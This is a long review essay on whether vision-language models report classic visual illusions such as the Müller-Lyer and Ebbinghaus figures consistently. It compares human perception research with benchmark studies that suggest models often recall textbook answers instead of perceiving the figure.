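# Whether vision-language models report visual illusions consistently, and what this shows about their representations

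## Visual illusions, vision-language models and what counts as consistency

The Müller-Lyer figure has two straight lines of equal length with short slanted strokes, called fins, at their ends. The fins fold inwards like arrowheads on one line and spread outwards on the other. Nearly everyone sees the line with the spreading fins as longer. The German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer published the figure in 1889, and it became one of the best-known drawings in the psychology of vision.

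*Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) defines a visual illusion as a mismatch between the physical properties of a stimulus and the way someone perceives it. *Stimulus Determinants of the Müller-Lyer Illusion and its Decrement* (Dewar, 1965) adds that the mismatch becomes obvious when one removes the inducer, the part of the drawing that causes it. In the Müller-Lyer figure the inducers are the fins, and the two lines look equal when the fins are covered. In the Ebbinghaus figure the inducers are rings of circles around two equal discs, and the disc among small circles looks bigger than the disc among large ones.

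A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Asked which line in the Müller-Lyer figure looks longer, a VLM will often pick the line that a person would pick. This answer is an appearance report, because it concerns how the image looks. A physical-fact question asks what is in the image, such as which line is actually longer. People can check for themselves how a figure looks to them. With a model, an outsider can see the image that goes in and the text that comes out, but it is an open question whether anything in between counts as the image looking a certain way to the model.

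### What persists in people

Someone who measures both Müller-Lyer lines with a ruler and finds them equal still sees them as unequal. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, takes this persistence to be what makes illusions informative about perception rather than judgement. If the lines looked unequal because the viewer had drawn that conclusion from evidence, better evidence, such as a ruler measurement, should change how they look. It does not, so some stage of vision must work out length without using what the viewer knows.

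Pylyshyn (1999) gave this idea its standard name, cognitive impenetrability. *Is vision continuous with cognition?* argues that early vision, an important part of visual perception, has no access to a person's relevant expectations, knowledge or interests while it operates. Illusions are part of the evidence. According to a Middlebury College summary of the argument, people can still use what they know to direct their attention before early vision starts and to decide what they are looking at after it finishes.

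Many psychologists came to think otherwise, and over two decades hundreds of papers reported that desires, emotions and even words change what people see. Firestone and Scholl (2016) disagreed in *Cognition does not affect perception*. The *Précis of “Cognition does not affect perception”* (2019) concludes that there are no such effects and that a few pitfalls account for all the evidence in their favour. One pitfall is mistaking a change in what people judge for a change in what they see, and anyone who treats a VLM's answers as evidence about its vision risks the same mistake.

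The main objection comes from *Cognitive impenetrability of early vision does not imply cognitive impenetrability of perception* (1999), a commentary published with Pylyshyn's article. It argues that early vision is at best one component of perception, and that theories which give knowledge a role in seeing are mostly about the other components. That seems right as far as the Müller-Lyer lines go. They show that one stage is unaffected by what the viewer knows about length, but knowledge could still affect other stages. A comparison with machines needs only the narrow claim that learning the lines are equal does not make them look equal.

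Repetition, however, does weaken the illusion. The psychologist Charles Judd first studied this systematically in 1902. In Dewar's account, two people judged the figure repeatedly for days without feedback, and after nearly 1,000 trials the illusion had gone. According to Cerni's *The Effect of Practice on the Reduction of the Muller-Lyer Illusion* (1959), one of the two was Judd himself, who therefore knew what the figure was. When Judd turned the figure round, the illusion came back at or near its original strength, then faded faster than before. A group under Seashore found a similar decline in 1908 with 40 trials a day over 12 to 35 days. When two of their subjects returned two years later, the illusion had recovered completely.

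Two subjects are very few, and later experiments with more people found a smaller effect. In *Illusion decrement in intersecting line figures*, Coren and Girgus (1972) gave each of 40 undergraduates one of four figures, among them the Müller-Lyer. The students adjusted the figure until it looked right, for example until the two lines looked equal, and the size of their error measured the strength of the illusion. They then studied the figure for five minutes, repeating the adjustment every minute. All four illusions lost about 45% of their strength but were still clearly present at the end, and the decline seemed to be levelling off.

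In a longer experiment, Girgus, Coren and colleagues (1975), in *The assessment of components involved in illusion formation*, had people view one of two forms of the Müller-Lyer figure for ten minutes on each of five successive days. The illusion weakened with repeated viewing, then levelled off at a different strength for each form. It stayed stronger for the form whose lines had more opportunity to interact in the early, structural parts of the visual system. Girgus and colleagues attributed the illusion that remained to physiology and the part that faded to cognition. If they are right, a person's answer about an illusion already mixes distorted vision with correctable judgement, and there is no reason to expect a model's answer to be less mixed.

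The evidence is against the idea that practice weakens the illusion by letting people's knowledge of it affect what they see. *Destruction of the Müller-Lyer Illusion as a Function of Procedure and Pretraining* (Parker, 1962) reviews experiments by Köhler and Fishback in which the illusion declined in people who did not know they were seeing one. It also cites work by Mountjoy, who found that familiarity with the figure did not affect the decline, and that the illusion recovered in the 24 hours between sessions.

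Attention is a better candidate. In the five experiments in *Decrement of the Müller-Lyer and Poggendorff illusions* (2006), the illusion declined substantially when people kept scanning the figure between judgements, or when judgements were 20 seconds or less apart. With gaps of 40 seconds and no scanning, it declined only if the experimenters told people to ignore the fins and attend to the shaft. So an instruction can help if it tells people where to look. In Dewar's own experiments, people who practised on a figure with 60-degree fins later showed a smaller illusion on a 120-degree figure than people who had practised on the 120-degree figure itself. Dewar took this to mean that they had learned to attend to the line.

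But attention may not be the full explanation. Jeong, Han and Choi (2024), in *Specificity of tilt illusion reduction through perceptual learning*, studied an illusion in which a patch of stripes looks tilted because of the stripes around it. Fourteen students trained for five days, with feedback on every trial, and the illusion shrank reliably only for the surrounding orientation they had trained on. A general habit of ignoring the surround should have helped with the untrained orientation too, so Jeong and colleagues concluded that perception itself had changed. With 14 people and a difference that only just reached statistical significance, the result is suggestive at most.

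The method of measurement also matters. Dewar reports an experiment in which the illusion did not decline over 96 trials when the adjustable line always started out too long or physically equal to the other line. Expertise helps little. In *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions*, experts judged Müller-Lyer lines more accurately than other people (96% correct against 87%) when the lines differed by 28 to 36%, but no better when they differed by 4 to 20%.

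A person's illusions are stable from one day to the next. Mazuz, Kessler and Ganel (2023), in *The BTPI*, tested 143 people online on two consecutive days. For the Ebbinghaus figure, people saw a fixed disc among small circles and a second disc, in one of twelve sizes, among large circles, and chose the bigger of the two. They saw each pairing twelve times. The researchers used each person's choices to draw a curve and find the point of subjective equality, the size of the second disc at which that person chose each disc half the time. On average, the disc among large circles had to be 45.5% bigger for the two to look equal on the first day and 45.3% bigger on the second.

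Individuals varied considerably around that mean, with a standard deviation of over 14 percentage points, but their relative positions were largely stable. The correlation between people's scores on the two days was 0.85. It was 0.80 for the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make the apparently more distant of two bars look longer, and 0.70 for a weaker illusion in which a rectangle's height affects its apparent width. In *Is there a neural common factor for visual illusions?*, a 2026 study of 30 people and 13 illusions, repeated adjustments also agreed strongly for all but one illusion. However, the strength of a person's Ebbinghaus illusion is a poor predictor of the strength of their other illusions. The highest correlation that Mazuz and colleagues found between two different illusions was 0.31.

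### How an image becomes an answer

A VLM first divides an image into a grid of small square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vision encoder then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In the usual design, the vision transformer, every patch can draw on information from every other patch from the first layer, as Yang and colleagues explain. By the last layer, the vector for a patch on the edge of an Ebbinghaus disc may therefore carry traces of the ring around the disc. The design doesn't require those traces to distort how the model represents the disc's size, but this is one place where a distortion could arise.

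A connector, usually a small network, converts the encoder's output into vectors of the kind that the language decoder uses for words. The decoder is a language model. It takes in the image vectors and the question as one sequence and computes a score for every word (strictly, every word fragment) that could come next. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. If *z*ᵢ is the score of word *i* and *T* is a setting known as the temperature, the probability of that word is

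*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

The program then draws a word at random according to these probabilities. Suppose the scores for "left", "right" and "same" are 2, 1 and 0, and every other word has a negligible chance. At temperature 1, the program draws "left" about 67% of the time, "right" 24% and "same" 9%. At temperature 0.5, "left" rises to 87%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "left" approaches 100%, although the scores stay the same. Many current models also generate reasoning before they answer. That text goes back into the decoder and changes the scores for the words that follow.

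Small differences in size can be lost when a model converts an image into vectors. Mazuz and colleagues used a disc 85 pixels wide. A disc 5% wider would gain about four pixels, less than a third of the width of a 14-pixel patch, and the model could detect this only through a slight change in the vectors for the patches along the disc's edge. A wrong answer about two nearly equal discs may mean only that the vectors didn't preserve the difference.

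The design also affects the comparison with human persistence. The encoder commonly processes the image without access to the prompt, so telling the model that the lines are equal cannot change the encoder's vectors. Pylyshyn needed evidence and argument to show that knowledge does not alter early vision in people, whereas these encoders are isolated from the prompt by design. (Some models mix text and image from the first layer, and developers of commercial models often don't disclose such details.) If an isolated encoder did distort length, no explanation in the prompt would remove the distortion, but the decoder has access to the whole prompt and could correct for it. The decoder could also give an illusion answer when the encoder had distorted nothing, because of what it learned about illusions in training.

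Models had plenty of material to learn from, because the famous illusions appear throughout textbooks, encyclopaedias and puzzle pages, nearly always next to a sentence that says how they look and how they really are. Watanabe points out that when a model picks the top line as the longer-looking one, it may have registered a longer line, or it may have identified a famous drawing and repeated the usual human answer. A psychology student could give the same answer without seeing the drawing, if told which line had the outward fins.

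New images solve part of the problem. Scientific American's *What Does an AI Do When It Sees an Optical Illusion?* describes early, casual tests in which the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos gave GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, a photograph of sashimi under a blue filter. People still see the fish as pink, and the model's answers in these tests often matched what people see. Papailiopoulos had made the picture and nobody had posted it online, so the model could not have remembered it, but it could very well have known that sashimi is pink.

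### Four kinds of consistency

Calling a model's illusion reports consistent can mean several things, and a model may be consistent in one sense but very inconsistent in another.

The simplest kind is consistency across repeated samples of the same image and wording. Watanabe gave the models each combination of image and wording 16 times, in fresh conversations at temperature 1. Agreement across such samples shows that the model's probabilities favour one answer. It is weaker evidence than the day-to-day stability that Mazuz and colleagues measured in people. People change overnight, so a correlation of 0.85 is informative about them. A model with fixed weights and no memory of earlier conversations has the same probabilities from day to day, unless its developer replaces it. For the same reason, it cannot show Judd's practice effect from one conversation to the next.

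Consistency across rewordings is a stricter standard. A model should give the same answer to "Which disc looks bigger?" and "Which of the two discs appears larger to you?", and its answer should stay the same when the answer options are reordered. If the answers differ, they depend partly on how the question is phrased. Agreement alone proves little, since a model that answers "left" to every question is also consistent.

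Consistency can also be tested across changes to the figure. Colour, line thickness and position on the page should not affect the answer, but the inducers should, and in people the size of the illusion varies with them. Dewar (1967) varied the fins of the Müller-Lyer figure and measured the average error in millimetres. It rose from 5.1 with 1-centimetre fins to 8.9 with 4-centimetre fins, and fell from 8.9 to 5.4 as the angle between the fins widened from 30 to 120 degrees. An answer is stimulus-driven if it changes with the inducers in the right direction and cannot be explained by recognition of the figure or a bias towards a particular position or word. A model that gives the same reply to every version of a figure fails this test, even though its replies are consistent.

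Finally, a report of how a figure looks may or may not stay the same once the truth is known. Human illusions famously persist in this sense. Watanabe's instruction ladder tests models for this with a series of prompts that runs from a false statement about the figure to the true one. The wording of the question matters a great deal. A person who has measured the lines in a length illusion will correctly say that they look unequal but are equal. A model that switches to "same" after being told the truth may have mistaken a question about how the lines look for one about their actual lengths.

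### Four explanations of an illusion answer

If a model is given the Ebbinghaus figure and answers that the disc among small circles looks bigger, at least four things could have produced that answer.

The visual representation may be distorted. The image vectors would then encode the disc among small circles as larger than its identical counterpart, and the decoder's answer would accurately reflect that encoding. This case is the most similar to a human illusion.

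The model may be answering by recognizing the Ebbinghaus figure and repeating what people usually say about it, regardless of what this particular image contains. It might say that one disc looks bigger or that both are really the same size, depending on which familiar description the question prompts.

A learned description is more flexible. The model may have learned a general rule from many captions and explanations that a disc surrounded by small circles looks bigger than one surrounded by large circles. It could then apply this rule to a new drawing. To do so, it must correctly identify which circles surround each disc, so its answer depends on the image, but it doesn't need a distorted representation of either disc's size.

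The least interesting possible explanation is that the model guesses because it cannot resolve the sizes, or that it favours a particular word or side. Two studies of people show how to distinguish such failings from an illusion. *The BTPI* uses the curve of a person's choices, which an illusion shifts sideways and poor resolution flattens. *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience* had people classify the length of a line and also reproduce it. The Müller-Lyer fins changed both responses. When the experimenters paid more for one answer, or made it correct more often, people's classifications changed but their reproductions did not. One-word replies from a VLM provide no such second measure, though a tester could ask for an estimate in pixels.

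Three changes to the Ebbinghaus figure help to distinguish the explanations. The tester can remove the rings to make a control image, in which people see no illusion. The tester can also swap the rings to make a reversed figure, with the small circles around the other disc, or keep the rings and make one disc actually larger. In each case, the tester still asks which disc looks bigger.

| Explanation | Without the rings | With the rings exchanged | With a real difference between the discs |
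|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion in the visual representation | "Same" | The answer moves to the other disc | The real difference adds to the distortion or works against it, and the answer tips over at a definite size |
| Figure recognition | The usual answer, if the model still takes the image for the Ebbinghaus figure | The usual answer, which may stay on the old side | The usual answer, however large the difference |
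| Learned description | "Same" | The answer moves to the other disc | The disc among small circles, unless the difference is large enough to override the rule |
| Poor vision or response habit | The same guessing or the same favourite word as before | No systematic change | Misses the difference, with or without rings |

Some of these predictions depend on how the tester draws the images. Two bare discs hardly look like the Ebbinghaus figure, so a model that relies on recognition might pass the first test by accident. Rings of equal size around both discs make a harder control, because the drawing still looks familiar but no longer produces the illusion. It also matters where the tester introduces a real difference. Watanabe put 10% differences into some of the control images, which have no inducers, and this checks whether a model can see such a difference at all. Mazuz and colleagues varied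 the discs inside the rings, which measures the strength of the illusion.

Distortion and learned description make the same predictions in the first two tests. A model that sees the rings and knows the rule will say "same" when the rings are removed and switch its answer when they are swapped, as a model with distorted vectors would. Only the third test has much chance of separating the two explanations. A distortion has a size, about 45% for the average person in the display that Mazuz and colleagues used, and that size should change gradually as the tester alters the rings. Captions seldom say how much bigger one disc looks, so a rule learned from them gives no obvious point at which the model's answer should switch. Finding such a point would still not rule out a learned rule, because a decoder could weigh an accurate estimate of size against the rule, and its answer would also switch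 at some point.

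## Familiar illusions and look-alike figures that contain no illusion

The most direct way to compare a VLM with people is to show it well-known illusions and count how often its answers match theirs. In *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) did this with 100 images, which they made by editing 16 published illusions, for example by recolouring the discs in an Ebbinghaus figure. Three of their five types were colour illusions: objects that seem to keep their colour under a tinted filter, patches that take on the colour of their neighbours, and patches that shift away from the colour of their surroundings. The other two were illusions of size and length, including the Ebbinghaus, Ponzo and Müller-Lyer figures. In every image, two physically identical objects look different to people.

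The first of their four tasks asked whether the two objects were the same. Each model answered for a plain image and for a matching image with the illusion. Answering "same" for the plain image and "different" for the illusion counted as human-like, while answering "same" for both counted as no illusion. The researchers excluded an item if the model answered "different" for the plain image or replied with nonsense, because it had failed at the basic comparison.

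Across 12 versions of four models, an average of 15.6% of results were human-like and 35.4% showed no illusion. The most common outcome, at about half of results, was exclusion because the model could not tell that two identical objects were identical.

The other three tasks presupposed the illusion. A model had to say which ball looks blue, choose a word for how a given ball looks, or draw a box around "the smaller orange ball". To score, it had to match people's responses on both the original image and a flipped version. The best scores were 14.0%, 11.2% and 44.5%, respectively. Tossing a coin would score 25% on the first two tasks, and a model that always says "left" would score zero on the first. Such low scores could therefore result from a fixed response habit or from seeing no illusion.

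The boxes the models drew are more interesting, since a box has to move when the picture is flipped. In one of the two model families that could draw them, Zhang and colleagues also examined attention weights, which control how much each part of the image contributes to the output. In the larger versions, more weight went to the object people would have chosen. Without the inducers, the two objects received nearly equal weight. The inducers therefore influenced the processing, though a learned description could have the same effect.

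The paper's best-known finding is that larger models answered more like people. The correlation between model size and human-like answers was above 0.9 in six of eight comparisons, but each comparison had only four model sizes, and three of the eight correlations were significant at the 5% level. In the LLaVA family, human-like answers on the first task fell from 13 to 6 as the model grew. The researchers also took the expected answers from the literature and checked them within their own team, without an independent human sample.

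Two larger tests followed in 2024. HallusionBench, by Guan and colleagues, included edited versions of its images as controls, and IllusionVQA, by Shahgir and colleagues, asked 435 questions about 12 categories of illusion. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results for OpenAI's GPT-4V, which are now of historical interest only. The model solved 31% of the question pairs in HallusionBench and answered about 63% of the IllusionVQA questions correctly, compared with more than 91% for people.

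A better score on such tests would also have been hard to interpret, because a model can pass by repeating what people usually say about a famous figure. That answer matches what people report when the question is about how the figure looks, and it is accurate when the question is about fact. Low scores are ambiguous too. Ullman (2024) points out in *The Illusion-Illusion* that HallusionBench mixes real illusions with altered figures that contain none, so it is hard to tell which kind a low-scoring model got wrong.

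### Ullman's look-alikes

Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, used altered figures as the main test, drawing a look-alike without the illusion for each of ten famous images. The look-alike of the Müller-Lyer figure had lines of very different lengths. The look-alike of a grid in which people see faint grey blobs had real grey blobs, and the duck-rabbit, a drawing that people can see as either animal, became an ordinary duck. The other originals were the Ebbinghaus figure, Adelson's checker shadow, an elephant with an unclear number of legs, the Kanizsa triangle, the café wall, the Cornsweet edge and the confetti illusion, which uses coloured balls.

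All but the elephant also had a control, a simplified image used to check whether the model could answer the question at all. Without controls, a model that calls any two lines equal would seem to have mistaken the Müller-Lyer look-alike for the real illusion.

Eight models received these 29 images in December 2024, with plain questions such as "Which is bigger, the blue circle or the red circle?" Ullman scored each reply 1 if it matched a human-like response and 0 otherwise. For a real illusion, a model could score 1 by reporting the illusory appearance or by explaining that the circles only seem to differ. For look-alikes and controls, it had to report what was there.

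Only OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini recognized the real illusions, but they also mistook most of the look-alikes for illusions. The other five models (miniGPT, Qwen-VL, InstructBLIP, BLIP2 and LLaVA-1.5) did better on some look-alikes, but they were about equally mediocre on all three kinds of image. Ullman warns against giving them credit for those better scores, because a model that says "the blue line is longer" for every picture can score well by luck.

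In a second round, Ullman put the words "In the following visual illusion" before each question. The three leading models then labeled all or nearly all of the look-alikes as illusions, and also did much worse on the controls. The results for the five weaker models hardly changed.

Ullman concludes that the leading models were probably matching the image to something similar in their training data, and that their human-sounding answers to the real illusions are therefore suspect too. The first conclusion is well supported, since a person or model that calls two lines of radically different lengths equal is not experiencing the Müller-Lyer illusion. The second is weaker, because a model could have a distorted representation of the real figure and still answer from recognition whenever it can. The look-alikes do show that recognition was enough to produce an illusion answer in these models,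 so the same answer to the original figure is not evidence of distortion.

Ullman meant the controls to be easy, and they were not designed to resemble famous figures, but the three leading models described some of them as illusions. The wording of the question may have prompted this. "Which is brighter, the square marked A or the square marked B?" is close to the standard question about the checker shadow, and a model could recognize it without the picture. Ullman did not test this possibility.

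The experiment was small, as Ullman acknowledges, and one person scored all the answers. It had no human comparison group because Ullman took it as obvious that people would score 1 throughout, though a later test with fake illusions did include human participants. The missing comparison matters most for the second round, in which the prompt was false for every look-alike, since people may also go along with a questioner who tells them that a picture is an illusion, at least if they only glance at it. The scoring also treats "the red circle is bigger" and "it only seems bigger" as equally human-like, so readers can't tell from the scores which of the two a model tends to say.

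### Famous figures with a real difference added

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea with many more images of each figure. The paper is mostly about counting. When shown three-legged birds, Adidas shoes with a fourth stripe or flags with an extra star, the models usually gave the normal number. One of the paper's seven parts uses optical illusions. OpenAI's o4-mini had scored 71% on IllusionVQA, and the researchers suspected that it had memorized the common figures.

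The figures, drawn with code, cover six illusions: the Müller-Lyer, the Ebbinghaus, the Ponzo, the Zöllner (parallel lines that seem to tilt because of short strokes across them), the Poggendorff (a slanted line that seems out of line with itself where it passes behind a bar) and the vertical-horizontal (the upright of a T looks longer than its crossbar). The framework used to make them, by Makowski and colleagues (2021), has separate settings for the strength of the illusion and the real difference between the targets, which are the parts being compared. The correct answer can therefore change while the inducers, the parts that cause the illusion, stay in place. In the modified Ebbinghaus figures, for example, the two central discs differ in size.

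Each figure had 12 original and 12 modified versions, or 6 of each for the T, and every version came in three resolutions, for a total of 396 images. For each figure, the original and modified versions used the same physical-fact question, such as "Are the two red circles equal in size?" All five models could name each illusion in its original form, state the question that usually goes with it, and give the correct answer.

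On average, the models were right about 78.0% of the originals and 23.7% of the modified figures. A wrong answer to a modified figure is the answer that would have been right for the original, so the results are easier to read as the share of textbook answers:

| Model | Textbook answer to originals (correct) | Textbook answer to modified figures (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.2% | 95.0% |
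| o3 | 91.7% | 90.9% |
| o4-mini | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 42.7% | 34.1% |

For the first four models, the real difference had almost no effect on the answers. GPT-4.1 gave the textbook answer slightly more often when that answer was wrong. Sonnet 3.7 is the exception. It usually said that the targets differed, but did so somewhat more often when they really did. That could be a weak sign that it detected the difference, in addition to a general tendency to answer "no".

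The direction of these errors shows that the model was recognizing the figures. People who trust their eyes would say that the discs in the original Ebbinghaus figure are unequal. GPT-4.1 called them equal, and it also called unequal discs equal. A distortion like the human one could not explain why it called the original discs equal. Such a distortion would make unequal discs look equal only if the real difference happened to cancel it, which is unlikely across six figures and a range of strengths. This is a purer case of figure recognition than Ullman's experiment, because the questions did not ask how anything looked.

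The errors were also very stable. When Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Sonnet 3.7 five times on all seven parts of the test, the most frequent answer to a question made up 93% of the replies on average. Judged only by repeated samples, these models would have seemed highly consistent. Printing the name of the subject above the picture, for example "Ebbinghaus illusion", reduced average accuracy on the altered images from 17.1% to 12.6%. This resembles the effect of Ullman's prefix. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from the image raised accuracy by about two points.

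More capable models did not do better on the illusions. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 85% of the altered chessboards right, about twice the score of the best earlier model, but only 48% of the illusion questions, counting original and modified versions together. xAI's Grok-4 got 51% of the illusion questions right. Three small models trained to point at objects averaged 36% across the whole test, compared with 17% for the five commercial models, but scored only 50% to 56% on the illusions.

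The researchers tested 78 people on counting animal legs, and those who saw the altered animals for two seconds were almost always right. They did not test people on the illusions, so it is uncertain how visible the real differences were with the inducers still in place. The models may have made some errors on the subtler figures because they failed to detect these differences, but that alone would not produce the textbook answer nine times out of ten.

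### Whether editing the image corrects the error

If a model answers by recognizing a familiar illusion, editing the image or giving the model a measuring tool might get it to use what the image actually shows. The DataCV 2026 challenge, a competition at a computer-vision conference, became a test of this. Contestants had to get an existing model to answer yes-or-no questions about seven types of classic illusion, some original and some altered so that the usual answer was wrong. The images build on VI-Probe, a benchmark of graded alterations. Contestants could not train the model or use software to measure the figure and compute the answer. The final score was the average of the accuracy on originals and the accuracy on altered images, so a model that always said "yes" would get 50%.

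Zha and colleagues had the most successful method of the published entries discussed here. Their program identified the illusion from the wording of the question, then edited the picture accordingly. For size illusions, it cut out the two targets, mirrored one and laid it half-transparent over the other, so that any difference in size appeared as a ring around the edge. For the Poggendorff figure, it fitted a straight line to the visible segment and continued it across the bar. The researchers then prompted Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with instructions on what to look for and took the majority answer from five responses. The system reached 98.6% on the originals and 82.4% on the altered images, or 90.5% overall.

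On a small hand-checked sample, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.8% with a plain question and 98.4% with the full system. Comparisons among the methods that scored in between are less reliable. Zha and colleagues conclude that editing the image works better than changing the prompt, partly because general sharpening and contrast enhancement (74.5%) beat the best prompting method (72.6%). The reported sample size is 63 images, but these percentages and those of the other baselines all match whole numbers of images out of 51. If 51 is correct, sharpening and contrast enhancement beat the best prompting method by one image.

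Some of the improvement may also come from changing how large a difference must be before the model reports it. For the Müller-Lyer figure, Zha and colleagues dropped the image editing because it had not helped, and relied on a prompt that included the instruction "Only answer NOT EQUAL if the difference is truly dramatic". This instruction favours "equal", which is right for every original, but it would cause mistakes on altered figures with modest differences. One would expect such a rule to lower the score on altered images, though the researchers attribute the lower score to the difficulty of those images and to editing methods they had optimized for originals.

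They see their success as evidence that editing separates perception from memory. The success does show that Claude Opus 4.6 could make the comparison when the program presented it in a simple form. But the editing removes the inducers, which would help a model with distorted vision just as much as one that relies on recognition. In some cases the program had also completed the difficult step already. For example, it extended the Poggendorff line across the bar, so the model only had to check whether two lines met.

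Prompts without image editing did less well. In *Beyond Shortcuts*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) instructed an unmodified model to avoid estimating lengths and angles, to separate the targets from the background, and to question its first impression. The model got 70.5% of the originals and 67.6% of the altered images right. The top score on their leaderboard is 71.7%. One team got 83.3% of the originals right but only 34.8% of the altered images, which shows how easily a method can trade one kind of accuracy for the other. *Beyond Shortcuts* and the paper by Zha and colleagues both report second place in the same task, but their overall scores are 21 points apart, so they must be using different rankings. The gap is therefore not a reliable comparison of their methods.

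The failures are better evidence about the source of the error. In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, Wang and Wang (2026) gave models from Google's Gemini Flash family tools for drawing lines, cropping and placing crops side by side. Without the tools, the models were nearly perfect on original illusions and well below chance on altered images. With them, a model could draw a straight reference line next to a line in the Hering figure, where a fan of rays makes straight lines look bowed, and it usually put the reference line in the right place. In altered figures, the figure's own line visibly curved away from the reference, but the model often still answered that the curved line was straight.

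That error is the opposite of the human illusion, which makes straight lines look curved. It matches the textbook statement that the lines in the Hering figure are really straight. Wang and Wang suggest that nearly all the illusion pictures in training data are genuine, so models learn that anything that looks like one has the usual explanation. They doubt that the models inherited a human weakness, because the errors went in only one direction. Neither explanation has been tested directly, because none of these studies changed the training data. The model's vision may also have been too coarse to register the gap between the lines, even though people could see it. A model that can place a line at given coordinates may still be unable to see where another line departs from it.

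Wang and Wang's second example is less convincing. In the challenge's other task, a tool returned two colour codes that differed by one step in 255, and the model called the colours "effectively the same". They treat this as a failure of logic, but they also report that image compression can shift a region's average colour by several steps, so ignoring a one-step difference is reasonable.

In the experiments by Vo and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini had similar tools and could run code to crop and enlarge images. It used them for only 7% of the illusion questions. It got 76% of those right, but there were fewer than 20 of them, and the model had chosen when to use the tools. Overall accuracy on the illusions rose from 50.4% to 52.1% with the tools, since they can do little for a model that defaults to the textbook answer.

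Models fail on another kind of picture for a visual reason. In *SMSP*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) hid letters, digits and Chinese characters in textures and landscapes. People find them by squinting or stepping back, and ten participants recognized about 99%. Six leading models recognized at least 87% of the same characters on a white background, but under 30% in textures and about 5% or less in landscapes. The researchers then removed the fine detail from the images and shrank them, which is roughly what squinting and distance do for people. This raised the accuracy of the open model Qwen3-VL-8B from 13% to 84%.

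A digit hidden in a particular landscape has no famous answer for a model to recall. The model already had the knowledge it needed, and a change to the image that did not reveal the digit was enough to let it use that knowledge. With the classic figures, the models could often name the illusion and recite the explanation, but they made errors by doing so when the explanation did not apply. Editing an image can correct either problem, so a higher score does not by itself show which one was corrected.

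### Newer models and less familiar images

Photographs are an alternative to textbook drawings. For *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) collected 650 photographs in which, for example, perspective or shadow makes an object look like something else. They asked models over 3,000 questions about what is in the pictures, how to describe them and why they mislead. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 61.4% correctly and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 59.2%, mostly without extended reasoning.

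These recent models did not score high, but their scores are weak evidence about recall. The researchers wanted real scenes because models may have memorized the classic drawings. However, they found the photographs by searching the web for optical illusions in the real world, and those pictures may well have come with an explanation. The total score also combines recognizing objects with explaining illusions, so a model can lose points for reasons unrelated to memory or distorted vision.

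A little-known figure is a better choice. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) used a picture with a short slanted line in the lower left corner and a column of 11 dots on the right. The line would hit the top dot if it continued, but only 6 of 131 people chose that dot, and the average answer was between the fourth and fifth dot from the top. Three commercial models accurately named classic illusions such as the Müller-Lyer, but none of the four models in the naming test recognized this one in 80 attempts. All five models in the main experiment erred in the same direction as people, and they chose the top dot in only 2 of 299 trials.

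This rules out a remembered answer about this particular figure, but not guessing, because the correct dot is at the very top and every error has to go downwards. Watanabe and colleagues measured the error on a scale from 0 (the top dot) to 10 (the bottom dot), so a model that always picked the middle dot would score 5. People averaged 4.15. Three of the five models scored 4.91, 4.95 and 5.17, close to the score for always picking the middle dot. The other two, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 Instant, scored 6.04 and 7.78, further from the correct dot than either the human average or the middle dot. The researchers recommend putting the correct dot in the middle of the column next time. Until someone does, the shared direction of the models' and people's errors is weak evidence of a shared illusion.

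The newest results on classic figures come from Watanabe's instruction-ladder study. Watanabe drew 300 new images of 25 illusions, including controls without the inducers, and tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 with and without extended reasoning. When asked about physical fact, the models almost never gave the illusion answer and could detect real differences of 10%. This is a clear advance on the models of 2024 and 2025, which often missed much more obvious changes. However, a control without inducers is an easier test than a look-alike that keeps them.

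For the Fraser spiral (a set of circles that looks like a spiral), the Kanizsa triangle, the Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern, both models also gave the illusion answer to the control images, which lack the inducers (the elements that cause the illusion). Haiku 5.5 did the same for the rotating snakes, a still picture that seems to move. Watanabe takes this as a sign that the models were responding to the familiar figure rather than to the illusory effect. This explanation does not simply extend to the other 20 illusions, where the models did not make this error. Their answers to those must depend on the inducers in some way, but a control without inducers cannot show whether the answers would switch if the inducers were moved to the other side of the figure.

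## Reversing the figure and reversing the question

A model can give the textbook answer to an illusion without recognizing anything. Vo and colleagues asked whether the two targets were equal, so "yes" was right for every original figure and wrong for every modified one. Some VLMs say "yes" too often regardless of the image, and *VaPR* (2025) reports this tendency in three families of open models (LLaVA-v1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL). A model with a strong bias toward "yes" would do well on the original figures and badly on the modified ones.

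One remedy is to ask about each picture twice, once whether the targets are the same and once whether they are different. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, did this for 27 illusion figures. Eleven concern size or length, seven brightness or colour, and nine orientation or alignment. Their benchmark, VI-Probe, is the source of the competition images discussed earlier. They tested 15 models released in 2025 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba (the Qwen models).

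VI-Probe has four main kinds of picture. An original shows the classic illusion. In the Ebbinghaus figure, for example, the discs are equal in size. A perturbed figure keeps the surrounding rings but makes the discs unequal, at one of ten strengths, so the right answer for the original is now wrong. Two kinds of control show the equal or unequal discs without the rings. The percentages in the paper are consistent with 290 originals and 2,900 perturbed figures.

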